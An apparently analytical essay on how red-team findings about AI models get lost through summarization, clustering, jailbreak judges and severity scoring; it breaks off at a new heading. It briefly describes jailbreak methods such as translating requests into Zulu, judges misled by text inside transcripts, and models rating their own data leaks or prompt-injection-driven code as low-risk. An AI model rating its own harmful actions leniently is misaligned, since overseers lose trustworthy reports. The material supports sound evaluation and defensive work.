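*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that newer models still systematically under-represent minority positions. It tested 18 models on 3,000 written opinions, 300 for each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. To measure representation, the researchers asked people to write their own opinion and then rate how well a summary captured it. They trained a small model on these ratings to score all 18 summarizers. Any single score is noisy, because the small model's correlation with human ratings was only about 0.48, though this was far better than the 0.20 of the best general-purpose model tested for the same task.

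How much a minority view suffers depends on the model and on when the combining happens. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, used film reviews, where critics often disagree about the plot or the acting. In one condition, a model read all the reviews and combined them as it wrote. In another, a model first reduced each review to a list of aspects and verdicts ("pacing: negative"), a program merged the lists, and the summarizing model only had to put the result into words. GPT-4.1 then rated from 1 to 10 how well each summary preserved disagreement between reviewers:

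| Summarizing model | Combined while writing | Merged by a program first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| Llama 8B | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 |

The program improved the two Llama models' summaries but made GPT-5's worse. Aghaebe and colleagues also read the summaries of 50 films themselves. They found a strong bias toward majority opinions in Llama's summaries, while GPT-5's explicitly separated majority from minority opinions. They had picked films on which the models' scores diverged, so the sample exaggerates the typical difference between the models.

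A capable model that handles disagreement among film critics may still miss rare failures, because the minority among critics is large. About 40% of the films had directly opposing verdicts on some aspect, and a view that a third of critics share is hard to overlook. A failure in one transcript out of 2,000 is much easier to miss, and merging with a program wouldn't necessarily preserve it. The program looks for the overall description with the smallest total distance from all the reviews. If it simply adds up the distances, one dissenting source among 2,000 can't change the result, which makes the method reasonable for describing a film but poorly suited to finding a catastrophic failure.

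Summaries can also omit content because of its position in the input. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarize 50 European Parliament debates of about 25 speeches each. They then had another model reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and scored the reconstruction against the original speech. If the summary had left a speaker out, the score was close to zero.

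Two small models, Gemma3 4B and Phi-4, left out many of the speakers from the middle of the debate. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 represented early speakers best, and GPT-5 showed the least effect of speaking order. Adding an instruction to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly change this bias. The summaries were also less faithful to people who spoke languages other than English, even when the model worked from official translations, though this effect was smaller than that of speaking order. An attack in Polish from the middle of the red-team campaign would have both disadvantages.

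Working in stages reduced the effect of speaking order in all five models. A model first filled in a form for each speech with its issue, position, argument, proposal and a few quotations. It then summarized each field across all the speeches and wrote the final summary from those summaries. Wan and colleagues, by contrast, got less faithful summaries when they summarized documents separately and merged the results. Cunningham and colleagues think stages work when the pieces are natural units and the form suits the material. If they are right, stages should work well for red-team findings, since each transcript is one attempt and a form could record its goal, method, outcome and harm.

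The parliamentary results concern position, not rarity, since no speaker in a debate is rare in the way that the ten failures are. They matter here because position can affect a rare failure more than a common one. A failure that appears in 800 of the 20,000 transcripts will turn up at the start, middle and end of the input, but a failure that occurs once may be in a place where the model is likely to overlook it.

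### What grouping hides

The short label on a group of findings may be all that the writing model sees, and often all that an executive sees.

*Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2025) describes a method in which a language model periodically rewrites each group's label, and the new label then influences which texts join the group. The method sorts texts better than standard clustering on most of the tests, but the paper also gives examples of labels that leave out the one request that differs from the rest. In one example, a group contains two questions about booking train tickets and one request to cancel a ticket and get a refund, and the label is "Questions about booking train tickets." In another, people ask how to change a password, an email address or a username, and one asks how to delete an account permanently. The label mentions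 managing and modifying accounts but doesn't indicate that one of the actions is irreversible.

These are paraphrased illustrations, and Diaz-Rodriguez gives no rate, so they show that the error happens but not how often. Diaz-Rodriguez considers overshadowing inherent in any method that represents a group by a single summary, and recommends labels that list a few subtopics. In a red-team report, the equivalent of the refund would be one transcript in which the agent made a transfer, inside a group labelled "agent discusses fraudulent payments".

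Sampling can make this worse. To save money, a labelling model may read only some of the texts in a group, and Diaz-Rodriguez got good results with ten. If one transcript in a group of 100 is severe, a random sample of ten has a 90% chance of missing it. Choosing texts that differ from one another, as Diaz-Rodriguez also did, should improve the odds of including an unusual transcript, but only if the similarity measure captures what makes it unusual. The measure may rate a transfer the agent ran as almost identical to one it only described.

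A stricter test is whether automatic grouping can rediscover failure types that experts already know. Pi, Yang and Nguyen (2025) tried this in *LOGOS*, using records of teams of AI agents failing at tasks. These records resemble red-team transcripts, although nobody was attacking the agents. Experts had earlier drawn up a scheme of 14 specific failure types and three broader categories, for 17 entries in total. LOGOS tagged the records and merged similar tags, producing 30 groups. A model then matched the groups to the experts' scheme, and the researchers confirmed the matches by hand.

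The best configuration matched 15 of the scheme's 17 entries (88.2%). According to the appendix, no group matched *conversation reset* or *information withholding*, in which an agent keeps back something that another agent needs. Two other rows of the appendix table have the wrong names, apparently from a separate test on startup pitch videos, but the score of 15 out of 17 is consistent with exactly two misses. On average, configurations matched 80.4% of the scheme, missing between three and four entries.

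The table gives no frequencies, so it doesn't show whether the two missing types were the rarest. Withholding may just be hard to tag, because the evidence for it is something an agent didn't write. LOGOS does work against rare types, though, because after merging equivalent tags, it folds every tag that appears fewer than six times into a broader one, or deletes it if there is no broader one.

Under that cut-off, whether severe failures in the invented campaign survive as separate findings would depend on how many kinds there are. Suppose the judge flags nine severe failures. If all nine are of one kind and get the same tag, the tag survives, but if five are of one kind and four of another, both tags fall below six and disappear as separate findings. A data leak might end up under the broader tag "agent handles data incorrectly", and a failure with no broader tag would be left out entirely.

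Pi and colleagues had a good reason for the cut-off, because tagging one of their other datasets without this kind of clean-up produced more than 15,000 different tags, too many for anyone to use. They also call LOGOS a drafting tool and want researchers to review its output. LOGOS also produced eight groups that matched no entry in the experts' scheme, including one for authentication and credential errors that a security team would want to see. Automatic grouping can evidently add failure types as well as lose them, so comparing its output with a fixed list of known failures is an incomplete test.

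### Frequency alone does not decide what survives

In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes and colleagues (2025) tested something close to the idea that language models keep what is common and drop what is rare. Their results contradicted it, although the earlier evidence could suggest it.

They had 13 models summarize each of 581 documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. The documents were abstracts of medical trials, sections of papers in astrophysics and computational linguistics, and meeting transcripts. A model has to leave more out as the word limit shrinks, so the shortest summaries show what it prioritizes. They wrote questions for each type of document, such as which condition a trial treated, and measured how much of the answer each summary contained.

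The models included the focus of a trial and the condition it treated even in ten-word summaries, but mostly included study design and statistical significance only at 100 words or more. The paper concludes that a topic's frequency is "not in itself predictive of salience". Only 40% of the trial abstracts discussed biological markers and only 26% discussed adverse effects, yet summaries of the abstracts that mentioned these topics regularly included them.

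This is a real objection to the simple account, and the adverse effects strengthen it. They are the closest thing in a medical abstract to a severe red-team finding, and models kept mentioning them although most abstracts had none. The models' priorities were also stable, with correlations of at least 0.96 between repeated runs.

The result is consistent with the others because its "rare" topics were still fairly common. A topic in 26% of documents is about 500 times as common as a severe failure in the invented campaign. The procedure also excluded anything much rarer, because the prompt asked for questions that most documents of that type could answer, and the clustering step ignored any group of fewer than 15 questions.

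More importantly, each summary covered one document. When a model summarizes a single abstract, it has no information about the other abstracts, three quarters of which don't mention adverse effects. Adverse effects share a text of about 290 words with perhaps 20 other topics, and the model includes them because of their content. In a summary of 20,000 transcripts, the same sentence competes for space with thousands of others, many of which repeat one another. The model can detect this repetition, and a request for themes instructs it to treat repetition as importance.

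So both results can hold. Within one transcript, the kind of content seems to matter more than how common it is, which agrees with the finding that call summaries over-represent complaints. Frequency matters later, through cut-offs, percentages, single labels for mixed groups and limited space, most of which people chose and can change.

Two other results from Trienes and colleagues are reasons not to rely on a model's judgment of what matters, even when it summarizes one transcript at a time. First, what the models kept correlated only weakly with what experts in each field rated as important, at 0.24 on average. Three physicians all gave a trial's significant statistical results the top rating of 5, while the models' summaries implied a rating of about 2.5. Experts also disagreed with one another, especially in astrophysics, so part of the gap reflects the lack of a single right answer.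 Second, the models' answers about which topics matter were a poor guide to what they kept. The correlation averaged 0.33 and reached 0.56 for the best model. A summarizer may well rate data leaks as critical when asked and still leave one out. Planting a failure in a transcript would expose this in a way that asking the model would not.

These were models from 2024 and earlier, and newer ones may prioritize better, but they can still only summarize what the earlier steps pass on. In the invented campaign, the simplest change is to rate the severity of each flagged transcript separately and include every severe one individually in the report, whatever group it belongs to. This would raise each severe failure's chance of reaching the reader from 38% to as much as 90%. The judge's recall and the accuracy of the severity ratings would still limit that chance.

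## Tests of whether models judge attacks correctly

The judge's verdict reduces a whole transcript to "succeeded" or "failed", which shortens it more than any later step does. If a failed attack is marked "succeeded", someone who reads the finding may notice the error, but a real success marked "failed" is usually never recovered.

Even careful checks tend to re-examine only the attacks that were judged successful. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes a procedure in which a fast judge scores every reply, and five models from different vendors then re-judge each apparent success. An attack counts only if at least four of the five agree. This removes false alarms, but the panel does not review replies that the fast judge scored as failures, so it cannot catch successful attacks that the fast judge missed.

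Tests of judges are more relevant to red-team reports than the studies of summaries are, because they use real attacks on language models. But most use chatbot replies rather than agents' actions.

### How 100 successes become 117, or 7

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges' verdicts on 596 replies to harmful requests with the majority view of three human annotators. The replies came from HarmBench, a widely used red-teaming benchmark. One judge was a classifier that HarmBench's creators had trained for this task. For the other three, Gao asked small general-purpose models whether each reply complied with the request.

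The number of successes that a judge reports is the real number times its recall, divided by its precision. For a set with 100 real successes, Gao's results imply these counts:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Successes reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 117 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 7 |

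The classifier would catch 97 of the 100 successful attacks and add about 19 false alarms. Qwen2.5 3B would catch six. A manager who spot-checked its few flags would find nearly nine in ten correct and might well conclude that the judge was excellent, because checking only flagged results can reveal low precision but not low recall.

Gao suggests multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision. This turns the classifier's 117 into 97, close to the true count of 100, but it turns the smallest model's 7 into 6. Dividing by recall as well would bring both to 100. Measuring recall, though, requires someone to read and label replies that the judge marked as failures, and even then the correction fixes only the count and doesn't identify the 94 transcripts the smallest model missed.

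The three general models are weak by current standards, and Gao did not tune their prompts, so a newer model with a better prompt could have much higher recall. About 45% of the replies in the set were harmful, a far larger share than in most campaigns. Gao also found that text inside a transcript can mislead the model judging it.

### The same classifier in another test

Gao recommends a dedicated classifier over a general model. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested the same HarmBench classifier alongside seven other judges and got a different result. The test used 1,040 replies from two older Llama models under one type of attack. One researcher labelled every reply by hand and found 48 successes.

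The classifier missed 21 of the 48, so its recall was 56%, compared with 97% in Gao's test. Its precision was 82%, almost the same as before, so a team that tracked only precision would not have noticed the drop in recall.

GPT-4o, a general model, agreed with the human labels better than any other judge when its instruction spelled out what counted as harmful. It missed 9 successful attacks and wrongly counted 8 failed ones as successes. With three other instructions from published papers, it missed between 7 and 16 successful attacks. The scoring rule also affected the measured success rate. On one set of GPT-4o's ratings from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted as successes, and 1.3% when only a score of 5 did.

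Some of these disagreements are reasonable differences over what counts as a successful attack. On the newer Llama model, 14 of the classifier's 16 misses were replies to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. The annotator counted fake news as a success if it could plausibly cause harm, but another judge could reasonably use a different standard. Success is harder to judge in long conversations. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that a model may refuse the final request after giving away useful information earlier.

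Often nobody on the red team decides what counts as harm. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reviewed, only five had developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took theirs from earlier work or left the matter to the judge. A decision maker who reads "4% of attacks succeeded" may therefore be relying on a definition of harm that came with the software.

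### What "coin flip" means

The largest test, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), ran five attack methods on four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests. An automatic judge, StrongREJECT, scored the replies, and people labelled only those it flagged as harmful. One method made up to 10,000 attempts per request, so labelling the failures too would have spent the budget on plain refusals.

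They labelled 2,370 replies themselves. Annotators hired through the company Labelbox, who first had to pass a ten-question quiz, labelled another 4,272. A reply counted as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. By this standard, 1,437 of the 6,642 replies were harmful, so StrongREJECT's flags were right only 22% of the time. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless replies the wrong way round.)

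The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset that was half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would score 50%. Accuracy depended on the combination of attack and target model. When the attacker made the harmful request without disguising it, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from Gemma 27B. Replies from smaller models were slightly harder to judge, and some requests and categories of harm were much harder than others.

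Changing the score threshold didn't solve the problem. When the judge model JailJudge scored one harmful and one harmless reply from Llama 3.1 8B, it gave the harmful one the higher score only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

The test behind these figures left out every reply that StrongREJECT had rejected, including the refusals that almost any judge would recognize, so the figures don't mean that a judge gets half of a campaign wrong. In the study by Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, all eight judges gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040 replies, but the other 112 contained 39 of the 48 real successes. Overall accuracy can therefore look high even when judges disagree about most of the successful attacks, which a decision maker needs to hear about.

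The selection also means the study did not measure StrongREJECT's recall, because no person reviewed any successful attacks that StrongREJECT marked as failures.

Schwinn and colleagues recommend correcting success rates for precision, as Gao does, and collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flags are correct and errors are independent, the chance that the attack worked at least once is 22% with one flagged reply, 71% with five and 92% with ten. Stopping at the first flag favours attacks that make many attempts, because even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, 100 harmless replies have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction.

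Another proposal is to test with requests that judges handle more consistently. Keeping the 41 easiest raised average accuracy to 70%. This makes sense for a benchmark meant to compare attacks, but a red team that did the same would leave out the harms its judge assesses least accurately.

Adding judges helps less than it might seem because they often make the same mistakes. On some requests the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong, and when three misjudged a reply, the fourth usually did too. A panel of newer models may share fewer errors, but agreement among four of five judges is still weaker evidence than four independent opinions.

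### Which model looks weaker

A judge with a constant bias could still rank models correctly. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show why real judges may not. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

recall × α + false-alarm rate × (1 − α).

Two equally weak systems will get different scores if the judge's recall or false-alarm rate differs between them, even if its overall accuracy is the same for both. In their example, half of the attacks on each system really succeed and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%. Working backwards from those numbers gives, for 100 attacks on each system:

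| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 50 |
| Real successes that the judge catches | 38 | 45 |
| False alarms | 8 | 15 |
| Successes reported | 46 | 60 |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |

A report based on these verdicts would present System B to the decision maker as clearly weaker, even though the two systems differ only in how well the judge classifies their replies.

Chouldechova and colleagues also cite results that Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion published in 2024, in which changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. With a rule-based judge, the attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a judge based on ChatGPT, it was 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. A company choosing between them at the time could have picked either as the safer model, depending on which judge it used.

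Rankings of attacks can also reverse depending on how success is judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three small open models. Keyword matching, which counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, ranked translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic first, with a 96.0% success rate. A model judge with detailed scoring rules ranked the same attack last, at 2.7%. The researchers had no human labels for the whole set, but they read 50 of the final replies and found that keyword matching had wrongly counted 31 as successes, because these merely translated the request back into English.

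Neither the model judge nor a trained classifier in the same study was always stricter, so a reader can't simply adjust for one judge's strictness. The classifier gave the translation attacks 62.7%, far above the model judge, but it gave a science-fiction role-play attack 0%, while the model judge gave it 37.3%.

Model judges' comparisons are more reliable when the difference in success rates is large. For the two Llama models, the human labels of Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues gave attack success rates of 4.2% and 5.0%, which is no real difference. The HarmBench classifier made the older model look more vulnerable, at 4.4% against 1.9%, while OpenAI's moderation tool made it look less vulnerable, at 3.5% against 7.7%. Yet all eight judges agreed on which of two attack methods was more effective, because the gap was at least 58 percentage points. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports a similar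 result with four newer judges. They scored the same stored replies and disagreed about the level of success, but all four scored it higher under the attack condition being studied.

A repair that cuts the measured success rate from 60% to 5% has probably had an effect, but a fall from 12% to 9% could easily come from errors by the judge. Even after a larger fall, the replies need checking if the repair changed how the model refuses. For example, two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses for compliance.

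### A judge that is good enough for its task

A red team only needs a judge that works on its own transcripts, and it can check that. Rahman, Rohde and colleagues (2026), in *ATTCK-R*, drew 300 conversations at random from their own attacks and discarded 21 with broken formatting. Two cybersecurity doctoral students labelled the remaining 279 and settled their disagreements by discussion. The researchers then tested three judges on these conversations.

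The judges were compared by F1, which is high only when both precision and recall are high. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 86%, GPT-4o mini 66% and Qwen3 8B 62%. This is a good argument for validation, since a few hundred labels were enough to tell a usable judge from two poor ones. The best judge was a general model, not a dedicated classifier.

The check tested whether a judge could tell a violation from no violation, because the line between mild and severe violations was too subjective. But the study's success rate counts only severe violations, so the 86% doesn't show how accurate that rate is.

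How accurate a judge needs to be also depends on how often attacks succeed. Rahman and colleagues estimate that their judge misses 15% of violations and flags 12% of harmless conversations. If 60% of attacks really succeed, the formula gives a measured rate of 0.85 × 0.6 + 0.12 × 0.4, or about 56%, which is accurate enough for most purposes. In the invented campaign, where severe failures are rare, a judge with the same error rates would flag about 2,400 conversations, of which eight or nine would be severe failures.

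The real number of false alarms would probably be lower, because most of the campaign's transcripts would be plain refusals. The HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless replies in Gao's set, but only 0.6% in the set of Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, where most replies were refusals. A validation is therefore informative about a campaign only if its sample resembles the campaign's transcripts.

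### Judges that favour their own outputs

Companies often have a practical reason to use the attacked model, or a closely related one, to judge the attacks. If the judge rates familiar replies too leniently, it will miss failures.

Earlier studies found that models prefer their own answers, but much of this may be ordinary uncertainty. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a judge voted for its own answer on questions it had answered badly, then replaced that answer with an equally bad one from another model. The judge often voted for the replacement too. On average, this tendency accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, though some bias remained.

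Other studies also find that some bias remains. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families choose between pairs of answers to ordinary chat requests. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge of the same family than from the other judges, and controlling for quality barely changed this gap. The order of the answers mattered more, since swapping them changed the winner in 55.4% of cases.

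Hiding the name of the model that wrote an answer does little to reduce a judge model's bias toward its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did, and hiding the names removed only about 8% of the bias.

*CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of leniency when judges scored replies from their own model families. This is the closest evidence on whether judges favor their own family when deciding if a reply is harmful, which is a different task from choosing between two answers.

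When a model judges an agent's actions, how it receives the transcript may matter more than which model is used. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to rate the risk of an action either in a new conversation or in a follow-up to the conversation where the action appeared as their own. The models often rated the same action as less risky in the follow-up. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation and 0 in the follow-up. In another test, the follow-up format made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a prompt injection.

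Simply telling a model that it had written the code or taken the action had little effect. A red team that has to use the same model as target and judge can therefore avoid this bias by pasting the transcript into a new conversation, instead of asking the agent at the end of the attack whether it did anything wrong.

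## Comparisons of model and expert severity ratings

When a judge correctly marks an attack as successful, someone still has to decide how much harm the failure could do. That severity rating usually determines whether and how soon a person looks at the finding. Nobody appears to have published a large study of attacks on AI systems that shows whether models rate severity too high or too low.

Software vulnerability reports are the closest measured parallel to red-team findings. Both describe one flaw, give evidence for it, and usually explain what an attacker could do with it. Vulnerability reports also arrive faster than people can check them. According to Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026), notable organizations published about 1,500 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the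 previous monthly record.

Rating red-team findings differs from rating software flaws in two ways. A software flaw can normally be reproduced every time under the same conditions, while a model may fail once in 2,000 tries. Red teams also lack the kind of shared written standard that people use to rate software flaws.

### How CVSS turns a flaw into a level

The standard is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS. A rater makes eight choices, called metrics, each from a short list of values. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, set out the metrics of version 3.1, which amount to this:

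| Metric | What the rater decides | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker has to get | Network, adjacent, local, physical |
| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low, high |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None, low, high |
| User interaction | Whether another person has to take part | None, required |
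| Scope | Whether the attack affects anything beyond the vulnerable component | Unchanged, changed |
| Confidentiality | How much information the attacker can see | None, low, high |
| Integrity | How much the attacker can alter | None, low, high |
| Availability | How much the attacker can disrupt | None, low, high |

A fixed formula converts the eight values into a score from 0 to 10, which falls into one of five levels: none (0), low (0.1 to 3.9), medium (4.0 to 6.9), high (7.0 to 8.9) or critical (9.0 to 10).

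Suppose a logged-in attacker can exploit a flaw over the internet, under ordinary conditions and without anyone's help. If the flaw has a high impact on confidentiality and integrity, no impact on availability, and an unchanged scope, its score is 8.1, which is high. If the impacts on confidentiality and integrity are low instead, the score is 5.4, which is medium. A rater who misjudges only how much data is at stake can therefore assign the wrong severity level.

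CVSS suits an agent that leaks a customer list, but it would give a score of 0 to a chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent, because the reply exposes no private data, alters nothing and disrupts no service. Red-team tools use their own formulas, so mistakes about a particular CVSS metric may have no equivalent there, though mistakes in reading the evidence probably do.

### Eight models and 240 bug reports

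In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) asked models to score full reports from Huntr, a platform that pays outside researchers for finding flaws. Earlier studies had mostly used the short descriptions in vulnerability databases. For each of the 240 reports, the researcher and the software's vendor had already agreed on all eight metrics, and Feng and colleagues used the resulting score as the correct answer.

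The study tested eight models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, using four versions of the prompt: with or without step-by-step instructions, and with or without one worked example. DeepSeek-R1 already reasons before answering, so it was given only two of the versions, making 30 combinations of model and prompt in total.

The best combinations gave the correct severity level for 49.58% of the reports. Always answering "medium" would have been correct for 39.17%, and a classifier based on word frequencies was correct for 42.92%. With 240 reports, each of these figures is uncertain by about six percentage points. Further training raised one small model's accuracy to 56.25%, but the researchers chose its training settings using the same 240 reports, so that figure is probably too high.

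Every combination overrated at least 45.4% of the reports, and the worst overrated 91.0%, counting any score above the agreed one, even if the difference was too small to change the level. At least one combination was close to balanced, since it scored 47.9% of reports too low and therefore at most 52.1% too high. The combinations placed between 5.0% and 41.6% of reports two or more levels away from the right one.

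The models did worst on low-severity reports. When the prompt included an example but no step-by-step instructions, no model recognized more than one of the benchmark's 25. Seven of the eight models rated more reports "high" than the benchmark did. But overrating less severe reports didn't guarantee that a model would catch the worst flaws. Qwen2.5 7B rated only two reports critical, although the benchmark contained 43.

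All eight models date from early 2025 or before and were old by the time the study appeared. Feng and colleagues left out the newest models because of cost, and tried Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 on only four reports. They point out that more capable models in the benchmark did not score better, since DeepSeek-R1 never beat GPT-4o's best result. But the accuracy figures are still a poor guide to how a current model would perform.

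Some errors were arithmetic. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 405B both gave a score of 9.8 for a set of metrics that works out to 10.0. Using a program to apply the scoring formula to the model's metrics removes such errors.

### Why the ratings run high

Feng and colleagues then read the models' explanations for four reports in detail and found three recurring mistakes.

Models treated possible harm as actual harm. One report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files, for example to plant a login key. The agreed value for confidentiality was "none", because the flaw disclosed no data, but every model that produced a usable rating chose "high". DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was that overwriting files would let the attacker run code, which would expose data. A model rating red-team findings could reason the same way about an agent that drafted a dangerous command but did not run it.

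The models also treated large harm as evidence that an attack had crossed a security boundary. In one example from the CVSS specification, a flaw in Microsoft Word lets an attacker compromise all of a computer's system files. The right value for scope is "unchanged", because Word and the files it can reach fall under the same authority, but all eight models answered "changed". A newer model got it right, though it may have memorized the example. The distinction matters for agents too. An agent crosses a boundary when it opens one file belonging to another customer, but not when it deletes everything its user could delete, because the deletion does great damage without giving the agent any new access.

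Finally, models filled gaps in reports with worst-case assumptions. Reports on code libraries often leave out whether an attacker could reach the faulty function over a network. Models would label such a report incomplete and then rate the flaw higher. A red-team transcript can have a similar gap if it doesn't show whether the agent's payment tool was connected to a real bank.

This habit may explain why the models identified so few low-severity reports. One plausible route to serious harm is enough to justify a high rating, but a low rating requires evidence that no worse route exists. Reports seldom contain such evidence, because researchers have little reason to list what they couldn't do. Someone who runs the system may know that the agent's account has no permission to make payments, but the model is given only the transcript, which doesn't show this.

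Human analysts also sometimes assume the worst when information is missing. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) compares its ratings with those of the organizations that submit vulnerabilities. In NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Talos* (2026), one analyst changed an attack vector from "local" to "network" "due to lack of available Information". In NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Patchstack* (2026), another raised confidentiality from "none" to "high" because the submission listed no limiting factors. Assuming the worst is defensible for a release decision, provided the reader knows that a "critical" rating may be based on missing information and could be lowered if someone supplies it.

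The three explanations are plausible, but they are based on four reports. Nobody has counted how often each mistake occurs across all 240 reports, and the general upward drift would look much the same if one mistake caused nearly all of it.

### A form that separates evidence from claims

If reports mislead models by mixing what happened with what could happen, separating the two might help. Feng and colleagues designed a form for this and had a model fill it in from each of four raw reports:

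| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Component | What the flaw affects, and under whose authority it runs |
| Entry point | How the attacker gets in and who controls the input |
| Preconditions | Settings, logins or actions by a victim that the attack needs |
| Capability gained | What the attacker can do afterwards |
| Observed effect | What the demonstration actually did |
| Claimed consequences | The researcher's own words, quoted but not scored |
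| Unknowns | Facts that the report doesn't establish, listed for each metric |
| Behaviour summary | What the demonstration showed, without exploit code |

One report showed that a user could change an account's email address without entering the password. Claude Opus 5.5 read the raw report, reasoned that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, and scored the flaw 6.1, although the researcher had never claimed a takeover. When Opus 5.5 read the form instead, it still mentioned a possible takeover but scored the flaw 4.2.

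Both scores are medium, so the severity level didn't change. It's unclear whether 4.2 is more accurate. The score agreed on Huntr was 8.1 and the NVD's was 3.5, so the form moved the model's score closer to one published score and further from the other. Whoever fills in the form can also strongly influence the score. An earlier version of the form stated outright that the researcher didn't claim a takeover, and the score fell to 2.4, which is rated low.

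The form can also make a model rate too literally. In the file-overwriting case, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored only the harmless file that the demonstration had created and gave a 4.0, while Opus 5.5 gave a 7.5 using the same form. Feng and colleagues conclude that raters should score the capability the attacker gains, which lies somewhere between what the demonstration did and the worst imaginable outcome, but CVSS doesn't define how far beyond the demonstration to go.

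The list of unknowns may be the most useful part for red-teaming. With the form, Haiku 5.5 marked metrics as undetermined 26 times across the four reports, up from 10 with the raw text. A decision maker who reads "medium, or critical if the payment tool was live" knows to ask an engineer whether the tool was live, but wouldn't know to ask after reading only "critical".

### How Claude Mythos Preview's ratings held up

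The newest evidence comes from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and has used to find vulnerabilities in open-source software. The model rates each flaw it finds, and people then check some of those ratings. The ratings look excellent or poor depending on which published figure is used.

The earliest and most favourable figures come from *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). It reported that contracted experts reviewed 198 findings, agreed exactly with the model's severity level in 89% of them, and came within one level in 98%. The paper said that if this agreement held for the remaining findings, the model had found over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities. Tom's Hardware objected that a claim about thousands of severe flaws rested on 198 manual reviews.

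Six weeks later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported results for 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, found that 1,587 were real. They confirmed 1,094 as high or critical, which is 62.4% of all the findings and 69% of the real ones. The other 493 real findings were less severe, and the remaining 165 findings were not valid vulnerabilities.

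In the least favourable comparison, Mythos's severity ratings matched those from independent scoring and the software's maintainers for 13 of 27 findings, or 48%. The model overrated 13 and underrated one. It rated eight findings critical, 15 high and four medium, while the independent scoring and maintainers rated one critical, 16 high, eight medium and two low. All 27 findings had CVE numbers, which identify publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. Ynetnews' *AI finds vulnerabilities faster* attributes the analysis to the *Mythos Readiness Report* by Echo, a software supply-chain security company. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the details.

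By November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had published a full comparison for 1,868 findings by Mythos Preview and other Claude models:

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Claude's severity ratings exactly matched the firms' ratings for 88.0% of findings. Always answering "high" would have matched 65%, because the firms rated 1,222 of the findings high. Claude overrated 169 findings and underrated 56, so three quarters of its errors were overratings, the direction of error that Feng and colleagues found.

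The table shows that Claude rated 302 findings critical and the firms kept that rating for only 170, a precision of 56%. The firms considered 189 findings critical, and Claude had given 170 of them the same rating, a recall of 90%. It rated five of the other 19 medium or low. Of the 55 findings that the firms rated low, Claude also rated 27 low, a far higher share than the older models' one in 25, but it rated 26 of the other 28 high or critical.

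### Three reasons the figures disagree

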